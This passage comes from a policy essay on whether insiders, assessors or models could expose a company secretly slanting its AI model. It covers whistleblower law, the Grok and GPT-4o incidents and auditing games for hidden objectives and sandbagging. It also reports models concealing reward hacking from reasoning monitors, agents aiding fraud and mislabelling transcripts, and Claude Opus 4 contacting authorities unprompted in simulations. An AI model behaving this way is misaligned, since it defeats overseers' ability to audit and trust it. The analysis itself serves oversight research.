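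METR's staff differ from bank examiners in ways that matter to an employee with something to report. A bank examiner works for the government, so telling one about a violation is a report to a government agency, which section 1102.5 protects. METR's staff work for a private nonprofit. They can see a company's secrets only with its permission, and they cannot fine the company or order it to change anything.

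### Taking the test case to an assessor

Suppose the invented company in the test case hosts six assessors on the terms Anthropic gave METR. If they can see the training records, the number of people outside the plot who could find the slanted training examples rises from 34 to 40. The assessors also don't depend on the chief executive for their jobs. If they found the examples themselves, no employee would have to take a risk.

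But the assessors would have little reason to look through that file unless someone pointed it out. One of the 34 employees could lawfully do so if the company has told staff they may share such records with the assessors. This would not breach the nondisclosure agreement, because the company would have consented. The employee needs to be sure the permission covers the subject. An agreement about cyberattacks or loss of control might not extend to biased shopping advice, and handing over the file could then breach the contract.

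Even with permission, the employee would have no clear protection from dismissal. The company could say, as Korbak reports OpenAI did, that it objected to how the employee had communicated. An employee who answers an assessor's direct question is in a somewhat better position than one who volunteers the information, because refusing to answer would defeat the purpose of the arrangement. Having the question and answer in writing would be better still.

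As with an internal report, the safest approach is to go to California's Attorney General before speaking to the assessor. The company could still punish the employee for speaking to the assessor, but it would have to convince a court that the report to the Attorney General was not the real reason.

The employee should not do what OpenAI suspected the three researchers of doing. A Signal message to a friend at another safety organisation might get expert advice within the hour, but the friend has no agreement with the company, and the law would not protect the employee if the security team later asked to see the phone. A lawyer can also find an expert, and conversations with a lawyer are usually privileged.

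### Whether the assessor could publish

Under Anthropic's terms, the company could not stop the assessors from publishing a report, but it could dispute each detail. The training examples and the chief executive's messages are confidential, so the report would probably have to omit them. The assessors would want to keep one sentence, stating that the company had trained its model to favour the company's interests, contrary to its published values. The shop owner needs to know only that, and the sentence reveals no technical method. A narrow power to redact should not cover that sentence, though the company might argue that everything about its training is secret.

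OpenAI's terms seem to give the company more power to delay or prevent publication. An assessor can refuse a request for delay, but one that hopes to keep its access has a reason to agree. If the assessors' task were to test for dangerous capabilities, the company could also say that the slant was outside the agreed scope and that the assessors had no right to publish anything about it. An assessor that left in protest and said it could not explain why would at least alert journalists and legislators.

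The assessors could also report the suspected violation to the government in confidence, and they would have the same federal trade secret immunity as an employee. The company might still sue for breach of contract and would probably end the arrangement.

METR published its report on the July Hugging Face attack in late August, which gives an idea of how long publication might take. But that attack was already public, and OpenAI had asked for the investigation. In the test case, the chief executive would not want the report published, and a dispute over redactions could easily add weeks or months.

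If a single engineer had slanted the model without permission, the company and the assessors would mostly want the same thing. The company might still resist publication out of embarrassment, but it would find it harder to present the assessors' account as a betrayal of its secrets.

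## Real changes to model behaviour and who noticed them

Employees and embedded assessors can report only the model changes they notice. Several models have changed in ways their developers did not announce or did not intend. In the four cases below, users or the company itself revealed the change, and as far as the public record shows, no employee's report did.

| Case | What changed | Who knew | Who noticed first | How long it took | Role of an employee's report |
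|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4o, April 2025 | An update made the model flatter its users | Staff knew of the update but not its full effect | Some testers sensed a problem before launch, then users complained | Withdrawal began four days after the rollout started | Testers' doubts did not stop the launch |
| xAI's Grok, May 2025 | Someone added a political instruction to the system prompt | Whoever made the edit, whom xAI did not name | Users | Hours | None known |
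| xAI's Grok, July 2025 | New instructions encouraged politically incorrect answers | xAI staff and anyone who read the published prompt | Users | About two days | None known |
| Google training run, disclosed October 2026 | A penalty for shortcuts also affected the model's written reasoning | Nobody at first, because it was an accident | Google's researchers | Not clear from Google's figures | None known |

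### Changes that users could see

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, answers questions publicly on the social network X. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone edited its system prompt to make it give a particular response on a political topic. For a few hours Grok brought up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about other things, including a baseball player's statistics, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). When a user asked why, Grok replied that its creators at xAI had instructed it to address the topic, SpaceDaily reports.

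xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" the next day. It said that the edit had circumvented its review process for prompt changes, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts and to set up a monitoring team that would work around the clock. It did not say what had happened to the staff responsible, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* points out.

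The Decoder (2025) notes that xAI had given the same explanation for an incident in February, when users found an instruction telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation.

The May incident resembles the version of the test case in which a single engineer slants the model without permission, but outsiders have only xAI's word that this happened. Musk himself had accused South African politicians of pushing for genocide of white people. That doesn't show that he ordered the edit, since an employee could have made it to please or embarrass him. But a chief executive who had ordered a change could also blame a rogue employee, and only someone inside the company could easily contradict that.

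In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic messages and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI had recently told it not to avoid politically incorrect claims, and removed that directive on 8 July, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). Outsiders could read the directive because xAI had been publishing Grok's prompts since May, but the prompts would not have shown a change made through training.

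OpenAI's GPT-4o update is closer to the test case because it involved training. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A reward signal is a score that makes some kinds of answer more likely. Together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. The updated model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

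OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April 2025. By Sunday something was clearly wrong, and that night the company edited the system prompt to limit the damage. It started restoring the previous version on Monday. VentureBeat (2025) reports that the withdrawal followed widespread complaints.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said before the launch that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But the automated tests looked good, the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, and OpenAI had no test for flattery in its release process. It launched the update and later called this the wrong decision. The testers had used the model and knew the Model Spec well, but did not identify the problem as flattery. A compliance team or an attorney general could do very little with a report that a model feels slightly off.

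The public criticism was more specific. The day before the withdrawal, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the model clearly had different goals from those OpenAI wanted, and pointed to the Model Spec's section against sycophancy. He needed no confidential information, because anyone could compare the model's answers with the published Model Spec.

OpenAI expected the update to have a fairly subtle effect, so it did not announce the change. It has since promised to announce even subtle updates and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to delay a launch. These promises should help with accidents, but a chief executive who wanted to keep a change secret would not announce it.

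### Changes that companies disclosed

Users could not have noticed the Google case, because the affected model was never part of a product. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) described a training run in which a penalty for reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended) accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well.

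Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26% over the run, while words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent. The share of hacks that the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If these figures all describe the same set of hacks, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the start, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline in mentions.

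A colleague who checked this model by reading its reasoning would have concluded that it was improving. Google's researchers found the problem by comparing the reasoning with the solutions, and the company chose to publish it. An accident in a small experiment is fairly easy to admit, but a chief executive who had secretly ordered a slant in a model would have far more to lose from disclosure.

OpenAI has also disclosed problems voluntarily. In September 2026 it described six incidents under a new framework for reporting misalignment, including cases of models hiding errors and making up data, according to The Irish Times' *‘You do not answer to corporations or governments’* (2026). Reporting this misbehaviour by its models did not require the company to accuse its own leaders.

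Employees have also spoken out, but mostly in general terms. Novara Media's *OpenAI and Anthropic Staff Say Latest Models Will Soon Be Able to ‘Trick Us’* (2026) reports that at least 24 sources told Axios in November about their safety fears, and that some thought executives were out of touch with the risks. They warned about increasingly capable models but did not reveal a change that a company had concealed. A former OpenAI employee came closer to doing so by helping to expose Microsoft's early test of GPT-4 in Bing, although nobody had secretly altered the model's values in that case.

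### Why a subtle change would stay hidden

Users noticed the changes to Grok and GPT-4o because the behaviour was strange, appeared suddenly and affected many people. Someone who asked Grok about baseball could tell that an answer about South Africa was out of place without knowing anything about AI. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time of the GPT-4o update, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a modest change in tone would have reached many people who could compare their experiences.

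The shop owner in the test case gets a comparison that looks normal, and the company's service may really be the best choice. They also don't see what the model would have said before the retraining.

Suppose the old model recommended the company's service in 30% of such comparisons and the retrained model does so in 45%. Someone would need about 160 answers from each version to have a good chance of detecting the difference statistically. The shop owner has only one answer, and outsiders may no longer have access to the old version.

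A change that appears only with certain users or topics is even harder to notice. A legislator's aide may be one of a few hundred people who ask about a particular AI bill. If the model criticises one draft more than the other, the aide will probably assume this is an opinion or an ordinary mistake. Researchers who test the model on mathematics, coding and weapons knowledge would not see the slant.

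It also matters where the company makes the change, because users can sometimes get a model to reveal its system prompt. A model that doesn't reveal the prompt may still give hints about it. In *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026), researchers put a secret word in the system prompt, told the model not to reveal it and had the model write stories. A guesser who chose between two words picked the right one for 78% of the stories by Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 50% by chance. For GPT-5.4 the figure was 42%. When the researchers told the models to avoid every association with the word, accuracy fell below 50% for all seven models. A single word is a much simpler secret than a commercial bias, but the results suggest that users cannot rely on such hints.

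### Experiments in finding a hidden objective

Employees who don't know about a secret change to a model have better access to the model than users do. The closest evidence on whether they could find the change comes from auditing games, in which one group of researchers gives a model a hidden behaviour and another group tries to discover it.

Anthropic researchers ran an influential auditing game in 2025, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to pursue a hidden reward-hacking objective and keep it secret. Four teams with different levels of access then investigated the model without knowing the objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four found it.

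Anthropic later gave the same problem to AI agents. According to *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single agent solved it 13% of the time under realistic conditions. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised this to 42%, partly because single agents tended to fixate on their first idea. Success depended largely on interpretability tools, which examine the model's internal activity, and a search of the training data. Some employees have access to both tools, which ordinary customers lack.

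Other auditors have done worse. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game at the UK AI Security Institute with five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on some tests. After 160 person-hours, the auditors had classified only one model correctly. They had missed one of the underperforming models and wrongly flagged the three that weren't underperforming. With another 80 hours and permission to retrain the models, they classified two correctly.

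For a potential whistleblower, the false accusations are as worrying as the missed change. Even if the law protected the report, an employee who turned out to be wrong would lose credibility with colleagues and might not be listened to the next time.

Anthropic had better results on an easier problem in January 2026. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage the company's work but not to hide it, and mixed them with two harmless ones. A researcher who helps audit Anthropic's models before release correctly classified all five within two hours, with help from an automated auditing agent.

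On its own, the agent identified only one of the three saboteurs. It had produced about 2,100 test transcripts, and some of them contained clear evidence against the other two, including statements of intent. But averaging the results hid that evidence, and the summary report did not include it. The researcher found it by reading the transcripts with the highest scores for concerning behaviour. Employees who see only the summary of a safety test could miss a slant for the same reason.

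### Hidden behaviours that resemble the test case

*AuditBench*, from February 2026, gives the most detailed results. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained them not to disclose it when asked. An AI investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The researchers counted an attempt as successful if any guess was right.

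The investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time using ordinary conversation alone. The best additional tool, which used a second AI model to generate many varied texts for the target to complete, raised this to 58%. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the target. The average success rate across all tools was 22.2% for the hardest group, which had learned its behaviour from example conversations and had the stronger training against confessing. The six people in the test case could plausibly have used example conversations too.

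Two of the 14 behaviours closely resemble the slants in the test case. One is a subtle bias towards self-promotion, which the investigator found reliably through ordinary conversation because it appeared in many answers. The other is scepticism about AI regulation that appears only when the user discusses specific legislation. On the models that were easiest to audit, the investigator found this behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts by conversation alone, and in 15 of 16 with the best tools.

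The shop owner's biased comparison may therefore be easier to discover than the biased advice to the legislator's aide, at least if the model promotes the company often. To discover the biased advice, an investigator has to think to ask about particular bills, or have a tool that points to them. Sheshadri and colleagues observe that it is easy to check a hypothesis but hard to come up with the right one.

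These success rates may understate what companies could achieve in late 2026, because the investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and companies now have much stronger ones. But the researchers implanted each behaviour through narrow additional training, and such behaviours may be easier to find than a slant spread through a model's whole training.

People who can read the training data also had the advantage in the newest result. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, May 2026) found that auditors who could only question a model mostly missed a narrow secret loyalty, even when they knew whom the model favoured, but checks of the training data did find the loyalty.

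### What the 34 employees could recognise

The 34 employees who can open the training records have the kind of access that helped auditors most in these experiments. They may also be able to run the old version of the model next to the new one, and comparing 160 answers from each would then take minutes. Unlike the auditors, however, these employees are not looking for a hidden behaviour.

If an employee did look, a pattern would be more convincing than a few odd examples. Suppose the employee searches the training data for conversations that compare the company's service with its rivals, and finds 200 of them. The employee may think nothing of it if the company's service wins 70, but if it wins 180 and the examples leave out drawbacks that the company admits elsewhere, the data is hard to reconcile with the published values. Together with a before-and-after comparison of the model's answers,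 this would probably amount to reasonable cause under section 1102.5, even though it would not reveal who gave the order.

An automated investigator could help, but an employee would have to check each of its ten guesses against the records before taking any to the Attorney General. The company's logs might show those searches.

A hint from one of the six people who retrained the model would make the search much easier. Someone too frightened to file a report might still tell a colleague, "Look at its answers about the AI bills." The colleague would have a specific hypothesis to check and could report what they found without revealing the hint. Giving the hint is still risky, because Section 1102.5 would probably not protect a hint to an ordinary colleague, and a casual remark may be too vague to count as a disclosure.

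Instead of relying on chance, a company could also ask every new version of its model the same few hundred questions about the company's products, its rivals and pending legislation, compare the answers with those of the previous version, and send the results to the board and any embedded assessors. OpenAI added tests for flattery to its release process after the GPT-4o update, and a test for favouring the company would work similarly. It should quickly catch an engineer acting alone, unless that engineer runs the test. A chief executive could order staff to skip the test or change the questions, but more people would then have to know the secret, and the board might ask why the results had stopped arriving.

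## How long secrets last when insiders know them

An employee who recognises a hidden slant in a model may take years to report it, or may never report it. Nobody has measured how long such secrets last at AI companies. There is better evidence on corporate fraud, because researchers and investigators have recorded thousands of cases.

### Who exposes corporate fraud

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, examined 216 alleged frauds at American companies with at least $750 million in assets. They took the cases from shareholder lawsuits between 1996 and 2004, leaving out those that courts dismissed or that settled for less than $3 million. They read roughly 800 news articles per case to identify who first exposed the fraud.

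In 152 cases, someone other than the company's management or board exposed the fraud. Employees exposed 17% of these, more than any other group. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, exposed 14.5%, the media and industry regulators 13% each, auditors 10.5% and the SEC 7%. The true figure for employees may be higher, because they may have secretly tipped off some of the journalists. Even so, employees had the best view of these frauds but usually didn't expose them.

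The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners surveys its members about frauds they have investigated. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from January 2024 to September 2025. Tips uncovered 43% of them, and 55% of the tips came from employees, so employees' tips uncovered nearly a quarter of the frauds.

The median fraud lasted 12 months before anyone detected it. Frauds by ordinary employees lasted eight months, and frauds by owners and executives lasted 23. Organisations with a formal reporting channel detected fraud after a median of 11 months, compared with 17 for those without one. The channel may not explain the whole difference, since organisations that set one up probably take other precautions too.

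Frauds lasted a median of 12 months whether they had one, two, or three or more perpetrators. If each additional conspirator made a leak more likely, frauds by larger groups should have been caught sooner. But larger groups may have been better at getting around controls, which would offset the extra risk.

These frauds are mostly crimes against the employer, so the employer wants to catch the culprit. They are therefore a reasonable guide to the version of the test case where a single engineer slants the model without permission. If the chief executive orders the change, 23 months is probably too short an estimate, because the company benefits from the slant. ACFE also has no data on frauds that nobody has discovered.

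### Rewards and legal protection

Money seems to encourage employees to report. Under the federal False Claims Act, someone who exposes a fraud against the government can receive 15–30% of what the government recovers. These rewards are available more often in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare and 14% in other industries. The gap remained after they accounted for regulation and how hierarchical each industry was.

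Rewards might also attract false accusations, but healthcare had a lower share of frivolous lawsuits than other industries. The main weakness of the evidence is that the sample contains only 27 cases in which an employee exposed the fraud, so the gap could be considerably larger or smaller than it appears.

Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's protections for employees had any effect. Their data end in 2004, two years after Congress passed the Act, when the Department of Labor was still interpreting it narrowly. A stronger law might do better. But employees had good reason to fear retaliation, because 82% of the whistleblowers who gave their names said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had seen their duties change significantly.

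SB 53 and the AI Whistleblower Protection Act offer no reward for a tip. An employee in the test case might qualify for one under the False Claims Act if the company had sold the slanted model to a government agency by promising that it was impartial. If the government recovered $30 million, the employee would receive between $4.5 million and $9 million. That is three to six years of the average stock-based pay at OpenAI in 2025, so even a large reward might not tempt someone who expected never to work in the industry again.

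### Volkswagen's emissions software

Volkswagen's emissions scandal is a closer parallel to the test case than most frauds because the company secretly changed how a product behaved. From the 2009 model year, it sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected an official emissions test from signs such as the car's speed and the position of the steering wheel. The software ran the pollution controls properly during a test but turned them down on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had such software.

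In a 2017 plea agreement with the US Justice Department, Volkswagen admitted that supervisors in its engine development department had decided in 2006 to use software to cheat US emissions tests, after realising that the engine could not otherwise meet American emissions limits. When some engineers objected, a manager told them to carry on and not to get caught. In 2012, engineers investigating faulty parts explained the software to their supervisors, who encouraged them to keep concealing it.

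Outsiders eventually found the discrepancy. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group, paid engineers at West Virginia University to measure the emissions of three diesel cars on the road. The engineers were not looking for fraud. They published their results in May 2014. California's air regulator and the federal Environmental Protection Agency spent over a year asking Volkswagen to explain them. The company blamed technical faults and recalled some cars.

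In August 2015, a Volkswagen employee disobeyed supervisors and told the California regulator that the cars behaved differently during tests. The company formally admitted the deception two weeks later, and the public learned of it on 18 September. The secret had lasted about nine years from the decision to cheat and seven from the first sales of the cars. The employee's disclosure helped end it, but by then the regulators already had most of the evidence.

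The university engineers had two advantages over an outsider testing whether a chatbot is slanted. The law set a numerical limit for nitrogen oxides, but no law specifies how often a model should recommend its maker's products. The engineers could also compare a car's emissions in the laboratory with its emissions on the road, while the outsider may have no copy of the model from before the change.

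### A simple model of the wait

Suppose that N people know a secret and each independently reports it at a yearly rate p. Together they make an average of Np reports a year. The chance that nobody reports within t years is exp(−Npt), so the chance of at least one report is 1 − exp(−Npt). Setting this to one half gives the median wait for the first report, which is ln 2/(Np), or about 0.69/(Np) years.

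In the test case, six people carried out the retraining, and another 34 could find it in the training records. The reporting rates below are assumptions, since nobody has measured the real ones.

| People who know | Assumed yearly rate per person | Chance of a report within a year | Median wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5% | 26% | 2.3 years |
| 40 | 5% | 86% | About 4 months |
| 6 | 1% | 6% | 11.6 years |
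| 40 | 1% | 33% | 1.7 years |

The figures for 40 people apply only if the 34 already know about the change, and they don't. If each of them had a 5% chance per year of noticing it, on average fewer than one would know at any given time in the first year. With a reporting rate of 5%, the chance of a report within that year would then be about 29%, barely higher than for the six alone. Giving the 34 a reason to look at the records would therefore help far more than giving another 34 people access to them.

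Volkswagen's experience suggests that 5% a year may be too high for people who helped to create the secret. Suppose that an average of 20 employees understood the software between late 2006 and May 2014. That is a guess, though about 40 employees deleted documents when the scandal was about to break. Together they would have kept quiet for about 150 person-years. The chance of this is about 1 in 1,800 at a rate of 5% a year, and 22% at 1%. But Volkswagen is famous partly because its secret lasted so long, and other groups may be more likely to talk.

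The model predicts only how long it takes for someone to make a report. A regulator or company that receives the report can then take months to respond under California and European legal deadlines, and might not tell the public.

### Estimating the rate from exposed conspiracies

The physicist David Robert Grimes tried to estimate p from real cases. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, wanted to show that vast conspiracies, such as a faked moon landing, would soon fall apart. He used three secrets that came out:

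| Secret | People counted | Years until exposure | Estimated yearly rate per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| The National Security Agency's PRISM programme of internet surveillance | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 in a million |
| The Tuskegee study, which withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 in a million |
| Unreliable forensic work at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

To get these rates, Grimes assumed that each secret had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did. Even at the highest of the three rates, six people would keep their secret for a median of about 470 years. That is not a sensible forecast for the test case, because Grimes deliberately counted far more people than could have known, such as the agency's entire staff for PRISM. This made the rates very low, which suited his aim of showing that huge conspiracies would fail even if their members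 were extremely discreet.

The estimate depends heavily on how many people are counted as knowing the secret. Grimes mentions that 28 FBI agents worked on the hair analysis at the centre of the forensic scandal. If only those 28 had known, the chance of exposure would be about 0.4% per person per year, and the median time for a secret known to six people to come out would fall to about 26 years.

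Grimes also calculated the group's yearly leak rate as 1 − (1 − p)^N instead of Np. The two are nearly equal when Np is small, but his formula can never exceed one leak a year, however many people know the secret. For 40 people at 5%, it gives a median wait of nine and a half months, while Np gives about four. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) fixed the equations for groups that change in size but did not remove this limit.

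In *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, the philosopher Kurtis Hagen (2022) doubts that such a calculation can work at all. He points out that Grimes used only secrets that came out, and that nobody can count the ones that didn't. The three cases also have little in common. Researchers on the Tuskegee study published their results in medical journals, while Edward Snowden took great personal risks to reveal PRISM, so we would learn little about a third case by averaging the two.

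Hagen also discusses an objection by another philosopher, M Dentith, that none of the three whistleblowers had taken part in the wrongdoing. Each discovered it while working at the institution. This is a problem for Grimes, whose model concerns leaks by conspirators. For the test case, it suggests that the 34 employees who might stumble on the change are more promising witnesses than the six who made it.

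A leak may not end a secret either. Hagen gives examples of apparent confessions that most people ignored, and notes that many conspiracies need secrecy only until they have achieved their purpose. If the model's slanted advice is meant to influence an AI bill, a report made after the vote would be too late to prevent that, even if everyone believed it.

### Why insiders don't act independently

Grimes applied his model again in 2021 in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*. The paper states that the model assumes leaks are independent events and the process is "memoryless", meaning that a secret that has lasted nine years is as likely to come out in its tenth year as it was in its first.

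Neither assumption fits the test case. A chief executive would choose the six people deliberately rather than at random, and the obvious choices are employees who are loyal, have a lot of unvested stock, or already believe that the company deserves to win. They also face the same lawyers and contract, so whatever frightens one of them probably frightens the rest. OpenAI's exit agreements stayed hidden for years partly because hundreds of people were under the same threat.

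People also take cues from each other. An engineer who sees five respected colleagues carry on as normal may conclude that the change is harmless or that someone has approved it, and each of the five may be drawing the same conclusion from the engineer's silence.

Suppose instead that the company's staff are equally likely to be fearful, with a reporting rate of 1% a year, or confident, with a rate of 9%. The average is still 5%. For six people, the chance of a report within a year falls only slightly, from 26% to 24%. For 40 people, it falls from 86% to 65%, because having more people does not make a fearful workforce less fearful.

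The longer nobody reports, the more likely it is that the workforce is the fearful one. If 40 people have known for a year and nobody has reported the change, the probability of this is 96%, and the median wait from that point is another 1.6 years. This fits Beri and Baker's finding that most whistleblowers in their sample made their first report within a year of the discovery. People who have kept quiet for a long time have also become complicit, which gives them one more reason to stay silent.

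The same dependence can speed up disclosure. Once one person speaks, others learn that someone shares their doubts, and a second witness makes the first more credible. If a company visibly protects its first whistleblower, other employees could become more likely to report, and dismissing that person could discourage them.

### Fewer human witnesses

The number of people who know a secret also depends on how many are needed to do the work. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar of the research group Forethought, argues that leaders who wanted to seize power have always needed the cooperation of many others, such as soldiers and officials, who could refuse or raise the alarm. Advanced AI could do that work instead, so the leaders of an AI company or a government could act with very few people, especially if the AI systems were loyal to them personally.

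The argument also applies to much less dramatic plots. Retraining a model takes people to write or select the examples, run the training and test the result. If AI agents did most of this, the chief executive in the test case might need two people instead of six. At a reporting rate of 5%, the chance of a report within a year would fall from 26% to 10%, and the median wait would rise from 2.3 years to almost seven. The two would probably also be the most loyal of the original six, so the reporting rate would fall too.

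AI has not yet replaced most of these witnesses. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code, but that humans still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. This is somewhat reassuring, because people who steer a piece of work usually learn something about it.

But the figure covers code, while the slant in the test case is in the training examples, which models can already write in large numbers. The person steering a change may also see only a harmless part of it. A chief executive who wants to hide one project needs AI to replace people only on that project.

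Automation could also make some secrets harder to keep. AI agents can leave detailed logs of their instructions, and another model can read every training example, which no employee has time to do. Whether this helps depends on who receives the results, since a monitoring system that reports only to the chief executive doesn't add anyone else who knows the secret.

### Whether models should report wrongdoing

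If AI agents take over employees' work, they will also see much of the evidence employees used to see. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI systems should be able to report wrongdoing by the companies that make them, as long as clear rules govern how they do so.

The proposal has three reporting levels: the company's compliance staff, an independent auditor, and a regulator. A system would normally report to compliance staff first, but could go higher if they failed to act, or immediately if the matter was urgent. A report would count as protected whistleblowing only if the system had proper access to the information, made a serious allegation consistent with reliable evidence, and used an authorised channel. The institution that received the report would hide the system's identity and log every attempt to look it up.

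In the test case, slanted shopping advice would probably not count as urgent, so the first report would go to compliance staff who work for the chief executive. Slavkovik and colleagues acknowledge that a producer can monitor and modify how its system works, so a chief executive who has already had the model retrained could have it retrained again not to report. They still expect companies to resist the idea because of the cost, the security risk and the loss of their information advantage over users. It is unclear whether the EU's Whistleblower Directive would protect an engineer who builds such a system, or who would be liable for a false report.

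Some models have already tried to report wrongdoing without being asked. *Uh-Oh*, a Radical Compliance blog post for corporate compliance staff, describes Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. In some simulations, the model reported suspected wrongdoing to regulators, the police or the media, but it never contacted real authorities. The result inspired SnitchBench, which Willison ran soon afterwards. SnitchBench gives a model evidence of wrongdoing and records when it first tries to contact a government agency or the press.

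AI models sometimes report fraud to the police, but they can also make the opposite mistake and assist with it. In simulations that Anthropic described in 2026, AI agents helped users commit fraud, secretly changed code, and mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later. This inconsistency makes a model's reports of wrongdoing unreliable.

The main practical objection to letting models report wrongdoing is the number of false reports. If a model handled a billion conversations a year and wrongly reported one in 100,000 of them, investigators would receive 10,000 false reports a year from that model alone. The SEC received roughly 25,000 whistleblower tips in its 2024 financial year. People could also stage evidence to get a rival investigated. Users confide in chatbots about their health, marriages and legal problems, so there is also a good case for holding models to something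 like a lawyer's duty of confidentiality.

In Claude's constitution, Askell and Carlsmith accept that it could in principle be right for Claude to report severe misconduct to outsiders as a last resort. For now, they want Claude to essentially rule this out unless it has authorisation, because its judgment is not yet good enough, mistakes could do great harm, and society has no arrangements for handling such reports. Claude can still object or refuse to take part.

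The case for going further depends on who gives the orders. A model that always obeyed and never reported could help a chief executive retrain it and later models to be secretly loyal to one person. Refusal offers some protection, but it might not be enough in the test case. A request to write 200 comparisons in which the company's service usually wins looks like ordinary marketing. If the model refuses, the chief executive can have someone rephrase the request or use a different model, and nobody else learns that the model objected.

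A company could avoid much of the controversy by authorising a narrow kind of report in advance. The model that checks training data could send anything that contradicts the published values to a board committee and an outside assessor at the same time. This would not expose users' conversations, and people would check each report before acting on it.

In the formula, a thousand copies of such a system would count as closer to one insider than to a thousand. The copies have the same training and tend to make the same mistakes, so if one overlooks the slant, the others probably will too.
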